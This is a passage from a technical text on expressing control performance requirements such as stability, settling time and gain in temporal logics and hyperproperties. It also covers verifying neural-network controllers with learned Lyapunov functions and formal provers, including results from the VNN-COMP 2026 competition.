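A logic with infinitely many thresholds would still fail if it judged each run separately. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes this problem by distinguishing trace properties from hyperproperties. A trace property, like the LTL and STL rules so far, is a set of permitted runs, and every run of the system has to belong to it. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each of which is a set of runs. Clarkson and Schneider developed the idea for security. For example, whether a run's public output leaks a secret depends on what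 the system would have shown with a different secret, so the leak can't be detected from that run alone.

Stability is a hyperproperty that is not a trace property. Prabhakar and García Soto call a set S of runs stable if for every ε there is a δ such that every run in S that starts within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it. A set containing only the run of the k = 2.3 loop that starts at 0.001 satisfies this definition. For any ε, δ = 0.0005 works, because the run does not start within δ of the equilibrium and the condition holds trivially. A small enough δ works in the same way for any other single run that starts away from the equilibrium, and the run that starts at the equilibrium stays there.

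Each run therefore forms a stable set on its own, but the set of all the runs is not stable. If stability were a trace property, it would permit every one of these runs, and so the unstable loop would satisfy it.

The same argument applies to any finite number of runs, since δ can be smaller than the smallest nonzero starting distance. No finite set of tests can therefore refute stability, even if each recording were infinitely long. A run whose distance grows from 0.001 to 0.45 refutes a more specific claim, such as "runs that start within 0.001 stay within 0.1", which has fixed numbers and is a trace property.

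In Clarkson and Schneider's response-time example, requiring the mean response time in each run to stay below one second is a trace property, but requiring the same of the mean over all runs is not, because fast runs can make up for a slow one. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) adds optimality as another example. One run is enough to show whether the system reached its goal, but showing that it took the shortest route requires a comparison with other runs.

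The same distinction applies to settling time and gain. "The output settles within 20 steps" is a trace property, but requiring only that some single deadline work for all runs is a hyperproperty. *Realizing Omega-regular Hyperproperties* (2021) studies such requirements under the name promptness. In the k = 0.7 loop, for example, no single deadline works for every starting state in the region of attraction. Likewise, a gain of at most 2 is a condition on each run and its disturbance, but a finite gain is a condition on the whole set of runs, because each run may have a finite ratio while the ratios have no common upper limit.

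Removing runs from a system never breaks a trace property, but it can break a hyperproperty. For example, removing the fast runs raises the mean response time, which can violate a limit on it. Removing runs never breaks stability, because the definition of stability restricts only the runs that are present. An analyst can therefore replace a learned controller's network with bounds on its output, which gives a larger set of runs. If that set is stable around the equilibrium, so is the real loop's set of runs.

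Researchers have extended temporal logic with quantifiers over runs. One such extension is HyperSTL, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2017 to state security and stability requirements for physical systems, according to *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*. *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (Tan and Platzer, 2020) describes its stability formula as comparing a run of the plant with two constant runs. A constant run amounts to a number, so the two constant runs can serve as ε and δ. *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems* (2025) uses HyperSTL to plan robot movements that preserve security or avoid ambiguity, which are also requirements on several runs at once.

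### Fixing the tolerances: a web service

Many engineers need only one tolerance. Cámara, Weyns and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Bridging the Gap between Control and Self-Adaptive System Properties*, therefore fix ε and δ in advance. Their subject is self-adaptive software, which reconfigures itself while it runs, and they want to state control properties in a form that software verification tools accept. They round the output y and its target y° to a grid, sample them at intervals of τ, and write stability as

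|y − y°| < δ → □( |y − y°| < ε ).

The part before the arrow is outside the □, so it refers only to the first state. The formula is ordinary LTL, and Cámara and colleagues also give a probabilistic version for finding the probability that a run satisfies it.

They argue that asymptotic stability may be too strong a requirement because software variables take values on a grid anyway. But every equilibrium on a grid satisfies Lyapunov's definition, because if δ is smaller than the grid spacing, the only starting state within δ is the equilibrium itself, and the loop never leaves it. The formula with fixed tolerances is therefore more informative on a grid, but it is still a different property from stability. The unstable loop with k = 2.3 satisfies it for ε = δ = 0.5, and the stable loop with k = 0.7 violates it for ε = δ = 6.

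The running example is RUBiS, an open-source auction website. A load balancer distributes page requests among web servers, which fetch data from a database. When traffic changes, a controller can add or remove servers, though a new server takes time to start. It can also adjust a "dimmer" between 0 and 1, which sets the proportion of responses that include optional content such as product recommendations. The controller has three goals, in strict order of priority: keep the average response time r at or below a threshold T, serve as much optional content as possible, and use as few servers as possible.

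For RUBiS, the stability formula becomes |r − T| < δ → □(|r − T| < ε). Cámara and colleagues explain it as a rule that applies once the error becomes small. To express that rule, the whole formula would need another □ around it, because the printed version constrains only runs that start with a small error.

Settling time is a number instead of a yes-or-no property, so they turn to probabilistic model checkers. These programs, such as PRISM and Storm, take a finite model with random transitions and can compute the expected reward that the system collects before some event. If every step earns a reward of τ, the total is elapsed time, and the settling time is

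R^time_=? [ ◇□( |y − y°| < ε ) ].

This is the time until the error stays below ε for good, which is infinite if that never happens. For the accumulated squared error, each step adds the current value of |y − y°|² instead. This sum stops when the output settles, whereas the usual integral continues to a fixed end time.

Cámara and colleagues adapt the rewards to the site's priorities. One version adds up (r − T)² only while r is above T, because responding too quickly violates no requirement. Another adds up s², where s is the number of servers, while r is above T and until the response time settles. The second version combines a condition on one variable with a penalty on another, which a standard error integral does not do.

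At the time, PRISM and Storm could not evaluate this reward query because of the nested ◇□. The proposed workaround uses finite runs. A separate program first finds the states from which the error stays below ε until the end of the run and labels them p. The checker then evaluates the simpler query R^time_=? [◇p]. This leaves the difficult part of the temporal reasoning to the labelling program, and p guarantees only that the error stays below ε until the run ends, not permanently. The query also returns an expected time, so a low value can hide a few very slow runs. Cámara and colleagues call the work a first step and leave the formal assessment of actual controllers for later.

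### A logic that states stability exactly

Tan and Platzer keep every ε and δ by using a different logic, differential dynamic logic (dL). It describes plants given by differential equations x′ = f(x). The formula [x′ = f(x)] P means that P holds at all times along the run from the current state, and ⟨x′ = f(x)⟩ P means that P holds at some time. In this respect the two operators resemble □ and ◇. Unlike LTL and STL, dL also allows "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) over real numbers anywhere in a formula. Stability of the origin is then

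∀ε > 0 ∃δ > 0 ∀x ( ‖x‖ < δ → [x′ = f(x)] ‖x‖ < ε ).

This is the usual definition of stability, with [x′ = f(x)] in place of "for all t ≥ 0". The quantifier over ε replaces the finite list of thresholds. The formula quantifies over δ before the starting state x, so the same δ must work for all runs and can no longer be chosen separately for each one.

Tan and Platzer call the origin attractive if all nearby runs converge to it:

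∃δ > 0 ∀x ( ‖x‖ < δ → ∀ε > 0 ⟨x′ = f(x)⟩[x′ = f(x)] ‖x‖ < ε ).

This means that there is a starting distance from which every run eventually stays within any given tolerance. The combination ⟨ ⟩[ ] corresponds to ◇□, except that ε can now be arbitrarily small. Asymptotic stability is the conjunction of the two formulas.

Writing the definitions as formulas lets Tan and Platzer prove relationships between them inside the logic. For example, if the origin is stable, the ⟨ ⟩[ ] in the second formula can be simplified to ⟨ ⟩. This is because, for any tolerance ε, stability guarantees a δ such that a run that comes within δ of the origin even once stays within ε from then on. So it is enough to prove that each run visits every neighbourhood of the origin, which is easier than proving that it stays there.

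Exponential stability needs an extra step because the logic's polynomial terms include no exponential function. Tan and Platzer add a variable y to the plant. It starts at α²‖x‖² and follows y′ = −2βy, so it decays exponentially, and the formula requires ‖x‖² ≤ y at all times.

They wrote proofs in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic. One proof is about a pendulum that a motor holds upright by applying a torque k₁θ + k₂ω, where θ is the angle and ω its rate of change. The proof covers all values k₁ > a and k₂ > −b at once, where a is the strength of gravity relative to the length of the rod and b is the friction.

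Because the prover checks the definition of stability, it can catch mistakes in the conditions people use in its place. Tan and Platzer report that one published Lyapunov function did not work for the equations printed with it, and that a published list of conditions omitted the requirement that the function be zero at the equilibrium.

This approach takes human effort. Tan and Platzer's largest example, a nonlinear system with six state variables, required substantial manual arithmetic. None of their examples contains a neural network, and they leave the study of disturbances to the plant's equations for future work.

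### Which performance measures fit into STL

Deadlines and limits translate directly into temporal logic. *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues) collects templates for common requirements and compares which logics can express them. One of its rise-time examples requires a signal s to reach 2 within 8 time units after a trigger. In STL this is □(trigger → ◇_[0,8](s ≥ 2)).

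Overshoot needs more care. In their example, s should exceed its target of 1 by at most 2 during the 6 time units after it reaches the target. Their formula asks for some moment when s reaches the target and then stays at or below 3 for 6 units. It therefore accepts a signal that shoots up to 4 the first time, falls back below 1 and behaves well on the second attempt. An "until" ties the limit to the first crossing:

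□( trigger → ( s < 1 U ( s ≥ 1 ∧ □_[0,6]( s ≤ 3 ) ) ) ).

STL cannot compare a signal's values at two different moments. Boufaied and colleagues therefore find that it cannot require a signal to rise without dips, or limit the amplitude of an oscillation, which is the difference between a peak and a trough. Limiting overshoot to a percentage is difficult for the same reason when the starting value varies, because the permitted maximum then depends on y(0). For a fixed step from 0 to 1, a 10% limit can be written as □(y ≤ 1.1).

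Two richer languages remove this restriction. STL* can store a value for later comparison, and signal first-order logic has explicit variables for times and values. The extra power makes checking harder. The time needed to check a recorded signal against an STL formula grows in proportion to the length of both. It grows far more steeply for signal first-order logic, for which no tool existed when Boufaied and colleagues wrote.

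An atomic predicate refers to a single moment, so to express a bound on a sum or average, we can add a variable to the plant that keeps a running total. If z(t) is the sum of |y − r|² up to time t, then the rule □(z ≤ c) bounds the accumulated squared error by c. For the earlier loop that produced 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, z rises from 1 to 1.25 to 1.3125 and approaches 4/3, so the rule holds for c = 4/3 and fails for any smaller c.

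A bound γ on the gain from disturbance w to output y can be expressed similarly. Let z be the running sum of ‖y‖² − γ²‖w‖². If every permitted disturbance can also be stopped after any step, the gain is at most γ exactly when □(z ≤ 0) holds for every permitted disturbance, starting from rest. The verifier must then handle a plant with z as an extra state variable, whose update contains squared terms.

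| Requirement | STL rule | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Within β of the target from time T on | □_[T,∞)( \|y − r\| ≤ β ) | Nothing extra |
| Target reached within T after a trigger | □( trigger → ◇_[0,T] y ≥ r ) | Nothing extra |
| Overshoot at most M, for a fixed upward step | □( y ≤ r + M(r − y(0)) ) | A known starting value |
| Accumulated squared error at most c | □( z ≤ c ) | A running total in the plant |
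| Gain at most γ | □( z ≤ 0 ) | A running total and the disturbance |
| Some common deadline for all runs | None | A condition on all runs together |
| Mean response time over all runs | None | Averages across runs |

Each STL rule in the table contains a fixed number, so to find the actual settling time or gain, one has to repeat the check with different numbers and narrow down the smallest that succeeds.

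Boufaied and colleagues also classified the 41 written requirements for the system that controls a satellite's orientation. Seventeen describe functional relationships between signals, 15 concern the order of events, seven limit a signal's value, one concerns a spike, and one concerns an oscillation. One of the limits requires the pointing error to be below 2° from 2,000 seconds onwards, which a control engineer would call a settling-time requirement. This is a single project, but it suggests that rules about order can make up a large part of a real specification.

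### Rules that distances cannot capture

Stability and gain do not capture the order in which a system visits regions. Suppose a robot's home is the origin, "east" is the region where x₁ ≥ 1, and "west" is the region where x₁ ≤ −1. One controller moves the robot home in a clockwise spiral, turning its position by 90° and reducing its distance from home by 10% at each step. From (0, 2) the robot moves to (1.8, 0) in the east, then (0, −1.62), then (−1.46, 0) in the west. A second controller does the same anticlockwise, so the robot visits (−1.8, 0) in the west, then (0, −1.62), then (1.46, 0) in the east.

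Both robots are at the same distance from home at every step, so no measure based on that distance can distinguish them. They have the same region of attraction, settling time and accumulated error, and the same Lyapunov function proves both stable. Their gains are also equal, because mirroring a disturbance mirrors the run without changing its size. But only the clockwise robot satisfies ¬west U east ("no west before east").

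Clarkson and Schneider give the rule that every request eventually receives a response as an example of a trace property. In temporal logic, it is □(request → ◇response). A control engineer could model the request as a disturbance and the response as the output, but then a controller that ignores every request would have the lowest gain, since its output stays at zero, even though it violates the rule.

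Conditional requirements often depend on a system's mode of operation. The satellite's control system, for example, has an idle mode, a safe mode and two normal modes, encoded as whole numbers. A rule such as "in safe mode, keep the wheels below a certain speed" is easy to write in temporal logic. But the difference between two mode numbers has no meaning, so it makes no sense to speak of a small error in the mode.

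Some rules even forbid convergence. A patrol that must visit two separate rooms again and again, □◇a ∧ □◇b, can never settle at one point. Battista and Tonetta, in *Deriving Liveness Properties of Hybrid Systems from Reachable Sets and Lyapunov-like Certificates*, use a car that overtakes one obstacle after another and repeats three phases of driving forever. For such systems, they turn what a Lyapunov-like function proves within one mode q into an LTL formula:

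□◇( □¬R ∨ ¬q ).

Here R is a region that the function rules out in the long run. If the car stays in mode q from some point on, it eventually leaves R for good. For a system with only one mode, this reduces to ◇□¬R. The translation preserves that the state ends up outside R, but not how fast it gets there. It also works in only one direction, since the formula doesn't imply that any equilibrium is stable. "Proving temporal-logic rules for all time" covers proof methods for such formulas.

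Stability can still help satisfy a rule about order if someone plans the route first. Suppose a robot must stay in one region for at least two minutes before moving on, the kind of task that *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems* expresses in STL. The predicates measure distance, and a planner computes a reference run that satisfies the formula with a robustness degree of 0.3 metres. If the controller provably keeps the robot within 0.2 metres of the reference at every moment, the actual run satisfies the formula too. The reference sets the order of the tasks, and the tracking guarantee ensures that the actual run preserves it. But when requests arrive at unpredictable times, no single reference run can cover them all, and someone has to verify the conditional rule itself.

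## Proving stability with a Lyapunov function

A planned route is useful only if the controller brings the robot back to it after a deviation. A Lyapunov function can prove this, because its value falls at every step until the robot is back on the route. This decrease can be checked one step of the control loop at a time, without computing whole runs. When the controller is a neural network, the Lyapunov function is often a second network, and a solver has to prove that its value falls at every step under that controller.

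### The conditions and the level set

Write x⁺ = f(x, π(x)) for the next state of the closed loop, put the equilibrium at 0, and let X be a closed, bounded region around it. A continuous function V is a Lyapunov function on X if

V(0) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for every other x in X,

V(x⁺) < V(x) for every x in X except 0.

For the small loop with k = 0.7, V(x) = |x| meets all three conditions on any closed interval inside −5 < x < 5, because |x| shrinks at every step there.

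A run can leave X while V is still falling, so a falling V doesn't by itself prove that every run from X converges. Take the loop x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 5x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ with V(x) = x₁² + 100x₂², and let X be the square where |x₁| and |x₂| are at most 1. The drop in one step is V(x) − V(x⁺) = 0.75x₁² − 5x₁x₂ + 50x₂², which is positive everywhere except at the origin. But the state (0, 1) moves to (5, 0.5), far outside the square, even though V falls from 100 to 50. If the equations are different outside the square, for instance because a motor has reached its limit, the run may never come back.

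Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, deal with this by keeping only part of X. Let X_outer be a larger region that contains every state the loop can reach from X in one step, and let c* be the lowest value of V in the part of X_outer outside X. For any positive c below c*, consider the level set

R = { x in X : V(x) < c }.

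No run leaves R. If x is in R, then V(x⁺) < V(x) < c. The next state x⁺ lies in X_outer, and if it were outside X, V(x⁺) would be at least c*, which is more than c. So x⁺ is in X with V(x⁺) < c, which means it is in R. In the example, c* is 1 and R is the ellipse x₁² + 100x₂² < 1. Its area is about 0.31, compared with 4 for the square.

Every run in R also converges to the equilibrium. V falls along the run, so it approaches some limit L. If L were positive, the run would stay among states where V lies between L and c. On that set the drop V(x) − V(x⁺) is continuous and always positive, so it has a smallest value d > 0, and after more than c/d steps V would be negative, which is impossible. So V approaches 0, and the state approaches the equilibrium, the only point where V is 0. The equilibrium is also stable, because for any ε > 0 some smaller level set fits within ε of it, and runs that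 start in that set never leave. The equilibrium is therefore asymptotically stable, and R lies inside its region of attraction.

In continuous time, the third condition is that V has a negative rate of change along the run. X_outer is then unnecessary, because a continuous run can't jump over the boundary of a level set.

*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry et al., 2021) requires V to decrease faster, with V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − ε₂)V(x) for a fixed ε₂ > 0. V then loses at least a fraction ε₂ of its value at every step, which gives exponential convergence.

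### Training against counterexamples

For a linear loop, solving an equation yields V directly. No such recipe exists for a loop with a neural controller, so researchers train V, and usually the controller too, until a prover accepts the pair. The procedure is a loop:

1. Propose a controller π and a function V.
2. Search for states that violate a condition.
3. Add these states to the training data and adjust the weights of both networks to reduce the violations.
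4. When the search finds nothing more, hand both networks to a prover.
5. If the prover finds a violating state, return to step 3. If it shows that none exists, the conditions hold on all of X.

Training reduces a penalty such as max(0, V(x⁺) − V(x) + δ), averaged over the sampled states. The penalty at a state x is zero when V falls by at least δ from x to the next state x⁺. A zero average guarantees this decrease only at the sampled states, so step 4 is still needed.

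The unstable loop with k = 2.3 illustrates one pass through the procedure. We keep V(x) = |x| fixed and change only k. Near zero, each step makes |x| 10% larger, so the violation |x⁺| − |x| grows with |x| until the controller saturates at |x| ≈ 0.435, where the violation peaks at 0.043. A search returns that state, and training lowers k to shrink the violation. Once k is below 2.2, no violating state remains near zero.

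Dai and colleagues use a solver that finds the state with the worst violation and, along the way, many states with smaller violations. They tried adding these states to a growing training set and, separately, adjusting the weights directly to reduce the worst violation. Ledesma Martin and Pauli search with projected gradient descent, which starts from random states, moves each one to increase the violation, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the region. This takes much less computation than a solver but can miss violations.

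They also found that training both networks together from random weights often fails, because a random controller tends to make the loop unstable, and an unstable loop has no valid V. They therefore first train the controller to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, which is the best linear controller for a linear approximation of the plant under a quadratic cost. They then train V to fit that controller, and finally train the two together.

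The shape of V can take care of the first two conditions in advance. Dai and colleagues subtract the network's value at the equilibrium, which makes V(0) = 0. That alone is not enough, because a ReLU network is usually linear right around the equilibrium and so falls below zero on one side of it. They therefore add a weighted sum of absolute values, which rises in every direction. Ledesma Martin and Pauli test several such constructions. The most successful, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network or PLNet, is V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where the network G stretches every distance by a factor between μ and ν. This implies

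½μ²‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ ½ν²‖x‖²,

so V is positive by construction, and only the fall of V remains to be proved. The bounds also limit how thin a level set can be. The ellipse in the example above, ten times longer than it is wide, would need ν/μ to be at least 10.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, use a different penalty to enlarge the level set itself. They lay a grid over the state space and count a grid point only if V decreases there and at every grid point where V is equal or smaller. Training maximises this count. They argue that the usual approach, which first finds a region where the conditions hold and then fits a level set inside it, often gives a set much smaller than necessary. They take the closed loop as given and train only V.

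### How the provers work

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether any values make a formula true. To prove a Lyapunov condition, one gives the solver the opposite claim, that some state in X other than 0 has V(x) ≤ 0 or V(x⁺) ≥ V(x). If no values satisfy this claim, the condition holds throughout X. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, explain which solver suits which plant. Z3 can handle unbounded state spaces but only polynomial equations. The unbounded problem is undecidable when the equations include sines or tanh neurons, so they then use a solver that works with intervals on a bounded region, such as dReal. If dReal reports that no violating state exists, that result is reliable. If it returns a violating state, the violation may not be real, because dReal allows for a small numerical error in this case.

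Mixed-integer programming instead looks for the largest violation. It maximises V(x⁺) − V(x) over the region, using variables that may be continuous or restricted to 0 and 1. Suppose interval arithmetic shows that a neuron's sum s lies between a negative number l and a positive number h. The neuron's output z = max(0, s) is then exactly described by

s = z − q, 0 ≤ z ≤ h·a, 0 ≤ q ≤ −l·(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

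If a = 1, q must be 0 and the neuron outputs its sum; if a = 0, it outputs 0. A neuron whose sum can't change sign in the region needs no switch a. In the k = 0.7 controller, for example, both neurons are on for every x between 2 and 3, so the input is −1 and the problem has no switches. Between 1 and 2, one neuron can change, so the solver must check two cases. Each further undecided neuron can double the number of cases, though a good solver rules out most of them in groups.

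This encoding is exact if the plant is piecewise linear too. Dai and colleagues therefore use plants that are ReLU-type networks, trained to approximate the real equations. Ledesma Martin and Pauli keep the original equations and enclose them between linear functions on each small cell of the state space. The maximum they compute is then at least the true maximum, so a negative result is still a proof. A V with quadratic terms, such as a PLNet, makes the optimisation harder.

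Bound propagation avoids exact optimisation by carrying bounds on the state through the controller, the plant and V, then checking whether the resulting upper bound on V(x⁺) − V(x) is below zero. If it isn't, the program splits the region and repeats the check on each part, a method called branch and bound.

In the k = 0.7 loop, for example, suppose x lies between 0.5 and 1. The exact next state is 0.5x, but bounding 1.2x and −0.7x separately gives a next state of at most 1.2 − 0.35 = 0.85. This is larger than the smallest current state, 0.5, so the check is inconclusive. On the half from 0.75 to 1, the bound is 1.2 − 0.525 = 0.675, which is below 0.75, so the check passes. The other half passes after one more split, at 0.625.

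α,β-CROWN carries linear functions of x instead of plain numbers, so it would notice that 1.2x and −0.7x partly cancel and need no splits here. For an undecided neuron it bounds max(0, s) from above with the straight line from (l, 0) to (h, h) and from below with a line whose slope it can adjust (the α in its name). The β part lets the bounds use the information that a split has fixed a neuron as on or off. The program runs many parts at once on a graphics processor. For 2025 its developers added a step that discards pieces of a region which can't contain a violation. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers found that it cut problem size and running time by more than half on neural Lyapunov functions.

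### The gap around the equilibrium

Both sides of V(x⁺) < V(x) are zero at the equilibrium, so near it the prover has to confirm a difference that is almost zero. In the interval example, the check succeeds on a part from a to b only if 1.2b − 0.7a < a, so b must be less than about 1.42a. Covering the states from 0.001 to 1 takes 20 parts, and each further factor of 1,000 toward zero takes about 20 more. No finite number of parts covers the states all the way to zero, because a part that starts at zero fails however small it is.

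Many papers leave a small ball around the equilibrium out of the check. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do this and state that the result no longer establishes asymptotic stability. Under extra conditions on how far one step can move the state, it shows that runs end up near the equilibrium and stay there, which is the rule ◇□(‖x‖ ≤ ε) for one fixed ε. The unstable loop B from the comparison with temporal logic passes such a check with V = r if the ball has radius 0.1.

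Recent work fills the hole by treating the ball separately. Near 0 a smooth closed loop in continuous time has the form ẋ = Ax + g(x), where the matrix A describes the linear part and ‖g(x)‖ ≤ C‖x‖². If the linear part is stable, there are positive definite matrices P and Q with AᵀP + PA = −Q. For V(x) = xᵀPx, the rate of change is then

V̇ = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ −q‖x‖² + 2pC‖x‖³,

where q is the smallest eigenvalue of Q and p the largest eigenvalue of P. This is negative whenever 0 < ‖x‖ < q/(2pC), so the calculation proves a whole ball at once, right up to the equilibrium. For ẋ = −x + x² with V = x², the radius comes out as 1. That can't be improved, because x = 1 is another equilibrium.

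Bechihi and Kapnopoulos add a quadratic term of this kind to the neural term in V and choose P so that V as a whole decreases near the origin. They then use dReal to check the remaining states. Hu and colleagues prove stability in an inner ball from the linear part of the loop and use an SMT solver only for the outer region. Both approaches prove asymptotic stability in the strict sense. They require the loop to be smooth at the equilibrium, which holds with tanh networks but may not with ReLU networks.

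For piecewise linear loops, Dai and colleagues avoid the problem in another way. They replace the strict inequalities with non-strict ones, such as V(x⁺) − (1 − ε₂)V(x) ≤ 0, and use the solver to check whether the maximum of the left side is exactly 0, reached at the equilibrium. In principle this works without an excluded ball, although solvers make rounding errors.

### From small plants to larger ones

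Bechihi and Kapnopoulos recount that early studies approximated Lyapunov functions with neural networks of only a few layers. Chang, Roohi and Gao's *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) used an SMT solver for its proofs and, according to Dai and colleagues, trained neural Lyapunov functions together with linear controllers for simple nonlinear plants. In 2021, Dai and colleagues replaced the linear controller with a neural network, to their knowledge for the first time. They applied their method to an inverted pendulum and to models of a drone flying in two and in three dimensions. A drone in three dimensions usually has 12 state variables (position, orientation and the rates of change of both). They point out that their method can't succeed on some plants, such as a unicycle, because no sufficiently regular controller can stabilise them.

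In 2023 Wu, Clark and colleagues extended the mixed-integer approach from plants that are networks to plants given by general nonlinear equations, and used gradient search to find counterexamples with less computation. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) used bound propagation and branch and bound, which scale better. The later method CT-BaB (certified training with branch and bound) uses such bounds during training, so that the resulting networks are easier to verify. Hu and colleagues have since dropped the assumption that the plant's coefficients are known. They estimate the coefficients from measurements and can require the Lyapunov conditions to hold for every set of coefficients consistent with the noisy data.

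Ledesma Martin and Pauli report region sizes and times in unusual detail for two plants, each with two state variables. One is a pendulum held upright by a motor, with its angle and angular speed both limited to ±12 during training. The other is a car that follows a circular path at constant speed, with its distance and heading errors limited to ±3. After a successful proof, they enlarge the square without retraining, verifying one ring at a time until a ring fails. The table gives averages over five training runs. Areas are in the units of the state variables, and times include training.

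| Form of V | Pendulum: first area | Pendulum: enlarged | Pendulum: time | Car: first area | Car: enlarged | Car: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 259 s | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 s |
| Quadratic, no network | 60 | 324 | 159 s | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 s |
| Convex network with absolute values | 50 | 256 | 239 s | 8.7 | 13.0 | 107 s |
| Plain ReLU network | 40 | 194 | 243 s | 9.8 | 16.0 | 135 s |

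All of these runs finished on a desktop processor within the 15-minute limit. (A convex network with a quadratic term, not shown, missed the limit in one of its five pendulum runs.)

The first areas are small compared with the squares in which V provably falls, again because of the thin-ellipse effect. The pendulum's square has an area of 576, of which the PLNet's level set fills only 23% and the plain network's fills 7%. In a follow-up with one training run per setting, tightening the limit on how unevenly the PLNet can stretch space from ν/μ = 4 to ν/μ = 2 raised the pendulum's first area from 147 to 262. The tightest limit also did best for the car, but the car's results otherwise followed no clear order.

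A neural V isn't always worth the effort. On the car, the plain quadratic function had more than twice the area of the best network and took about half the time. The pendulum is also a fairly easy plant, since its motor can produce about eight times the largest torque that gravity exerts.

Two state variables are a modest test because Ledesma Martin and Pauli divide the state space into cells, whose number grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten intervals per variable, two variables give 100 cells, six give a million, and twelve give a trillion. They list larger plants as future work.

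### Lyapunov conditions at VNN-COMP 2026

An annual competition tests neural network verifiers on the same hardware and problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 tools. The table compares the Lyapunov benchmark with two others related to control. In each, a tool must prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit.

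| Benchmark | Property to decide | Inputs | Cases | Proved / refuted | Tools that settled every case | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Lyapunov conditions between two levels of V | 6 | 80 | 68 / 12 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck | about 27 s |
| cersyve | A set respects the safety limits and no run leaves it | 2–6 | 12 | 6 / 6 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT | about 90 s |
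| ACAS Xu | Input-output rules for aircraft collision warnings | 5 | 186 | 139 / 47 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT | about 116 s |

On LSNC-ReLU, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any cases. NNV found nine counterexamples and PyRAT found eight. On ACAS Xu, by contrast, each of the 13 tools proved at least 54 cases.

The benchmarks differ in too many other ways to support the conclusion that stability is harder to verify than input-output rules. LSNC-ReLU has the smallest network, with 275 parameters against about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network, as well as a much shorter time limit and results from fewer tools. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed this benchmark and trained its networks with CT-BaB, which prepares networks for the kind of bounds that α,β-CROWN computes. The result does show that two general-purpose provers can now check Lyapunov conditions for a six-variable plant in seconds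 per case.

Vibecheck came second overall in the table. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

Settling an LSNC-ReLU case also does not fully prove stability. Each case covers a randomly chosen ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂, which excludes the equilibrium, and the proved rings together are not guaranteed to fill a level set. The plant is a small ReLU network trained to imitate the equations of a drone flying in two dimensions, so even a complete proof would apply only to the network. Any difference from the real drone would need a separate argument.

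The provers can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list at least one incorrect result for 8 of the 13 tools on the regular benchmarks. The counts range from 955 for Agate to one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA. These errors include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer traces many of its failures to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's one error was on a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from the usual search methods. On the three benchmarks in the table, none of the tools that settled every case received a penalty.

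But the scoring catches a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, since the organisers usually don't know the right answer. This safeguard is weak when only two tools can prove anything, as on LSNC-ReLU. In the long term, the organisers aim to make tools output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Rules that a proven level set does not settle

Suppose a prover has certified the level set |x| < 4 for the k = 0.7 loop. A run from 4.5 also converges and a run from 6 diverges, but the certificate covers neither. A certificate can leave out many of the states that converge. For the PLNet pendulum, the first level sets left out an average of 84% of the area that the enlarged ones later covered with the same controller. Simulations can estimate what fraction of the remaining states converge, with statistical confidence instead of proof.

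Runs that start inside a level set never leave it, so the set proves one kind of temporal rule, that these runs never reach a forbidden state outside it. It does not prove that they avoid forbidden states inside it, such as the band from 2 to 3, which the k = 0.7 loop crosses while V falls at every step. When only safety matters, a barrier function can separate the runs from the forbidden states without requiring convergence.

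The condition V(x⁺) < V(x) alone gives no deadline, because the drops can be arbitrarily small. The exponential version gives one, but it can be very loose. For k = 0.7 and V = |x|, the smallest percentage drop in V within |x| ≤ 4 is 5%, on the first step from 4 to 3.8. If V fell by only 5% at every step, the state would take 72 steps to get from 4 to within 0.1 of zero. The certificate therefore proves the rule ◇_[0,72](|x| ≤ 0.1), although the actual run takes 11 steps. A better choice of V could narrow the difference.

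A verifier cannot prove the order of events from V alone, as the example of the two robots that spiral home in opposite directions showed. To prove "no west before east", it must track where the robot is and which regions it has already visited, and V records neither.

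## Bounding performance under disturbance

The Lyapunov conditions compare V at one step with V at the next, assuming that nothing disturbs the loop in between. Real loops face gusts, bumps and sensor noise. To find out how strongly these affect the output, engineers usually bound the gain, which is the largest factor by which the loop can amplify a disturbance. The proof of this bound is a Lyapunov argument with extra terms for the disturbance and the output.

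### Storage functions

Let w be the disturbance and z the output that should stay small. Suppose a function V of the state is zero at the equilibrium, is never negative, and satisfies at every step

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ γ²|w|² − |z|².

Engineers call V a storage function, because it behaves like stored energy. The disturbance adds at most γ²|w|² per step, and the output uses up |z|². Summing over steps 0 to T − 1 cancels all the intermediate values of V:

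V(x(T)) − V(x(0)) ≤ γ² Σ|w(t)|² − Σ|z(t)|².

If the loop starts at rest, V(x(0)) is zero. Since V(x(T)) is nonnegative, Σ|z|² is at most γ²Σ|w|². This holds for every T, so the gain is at most γ. Without a disturbance, the condition reduces to V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −|z|², so V is also a Lyapunov function if z is nonzero everywhere except at the equilibrium.

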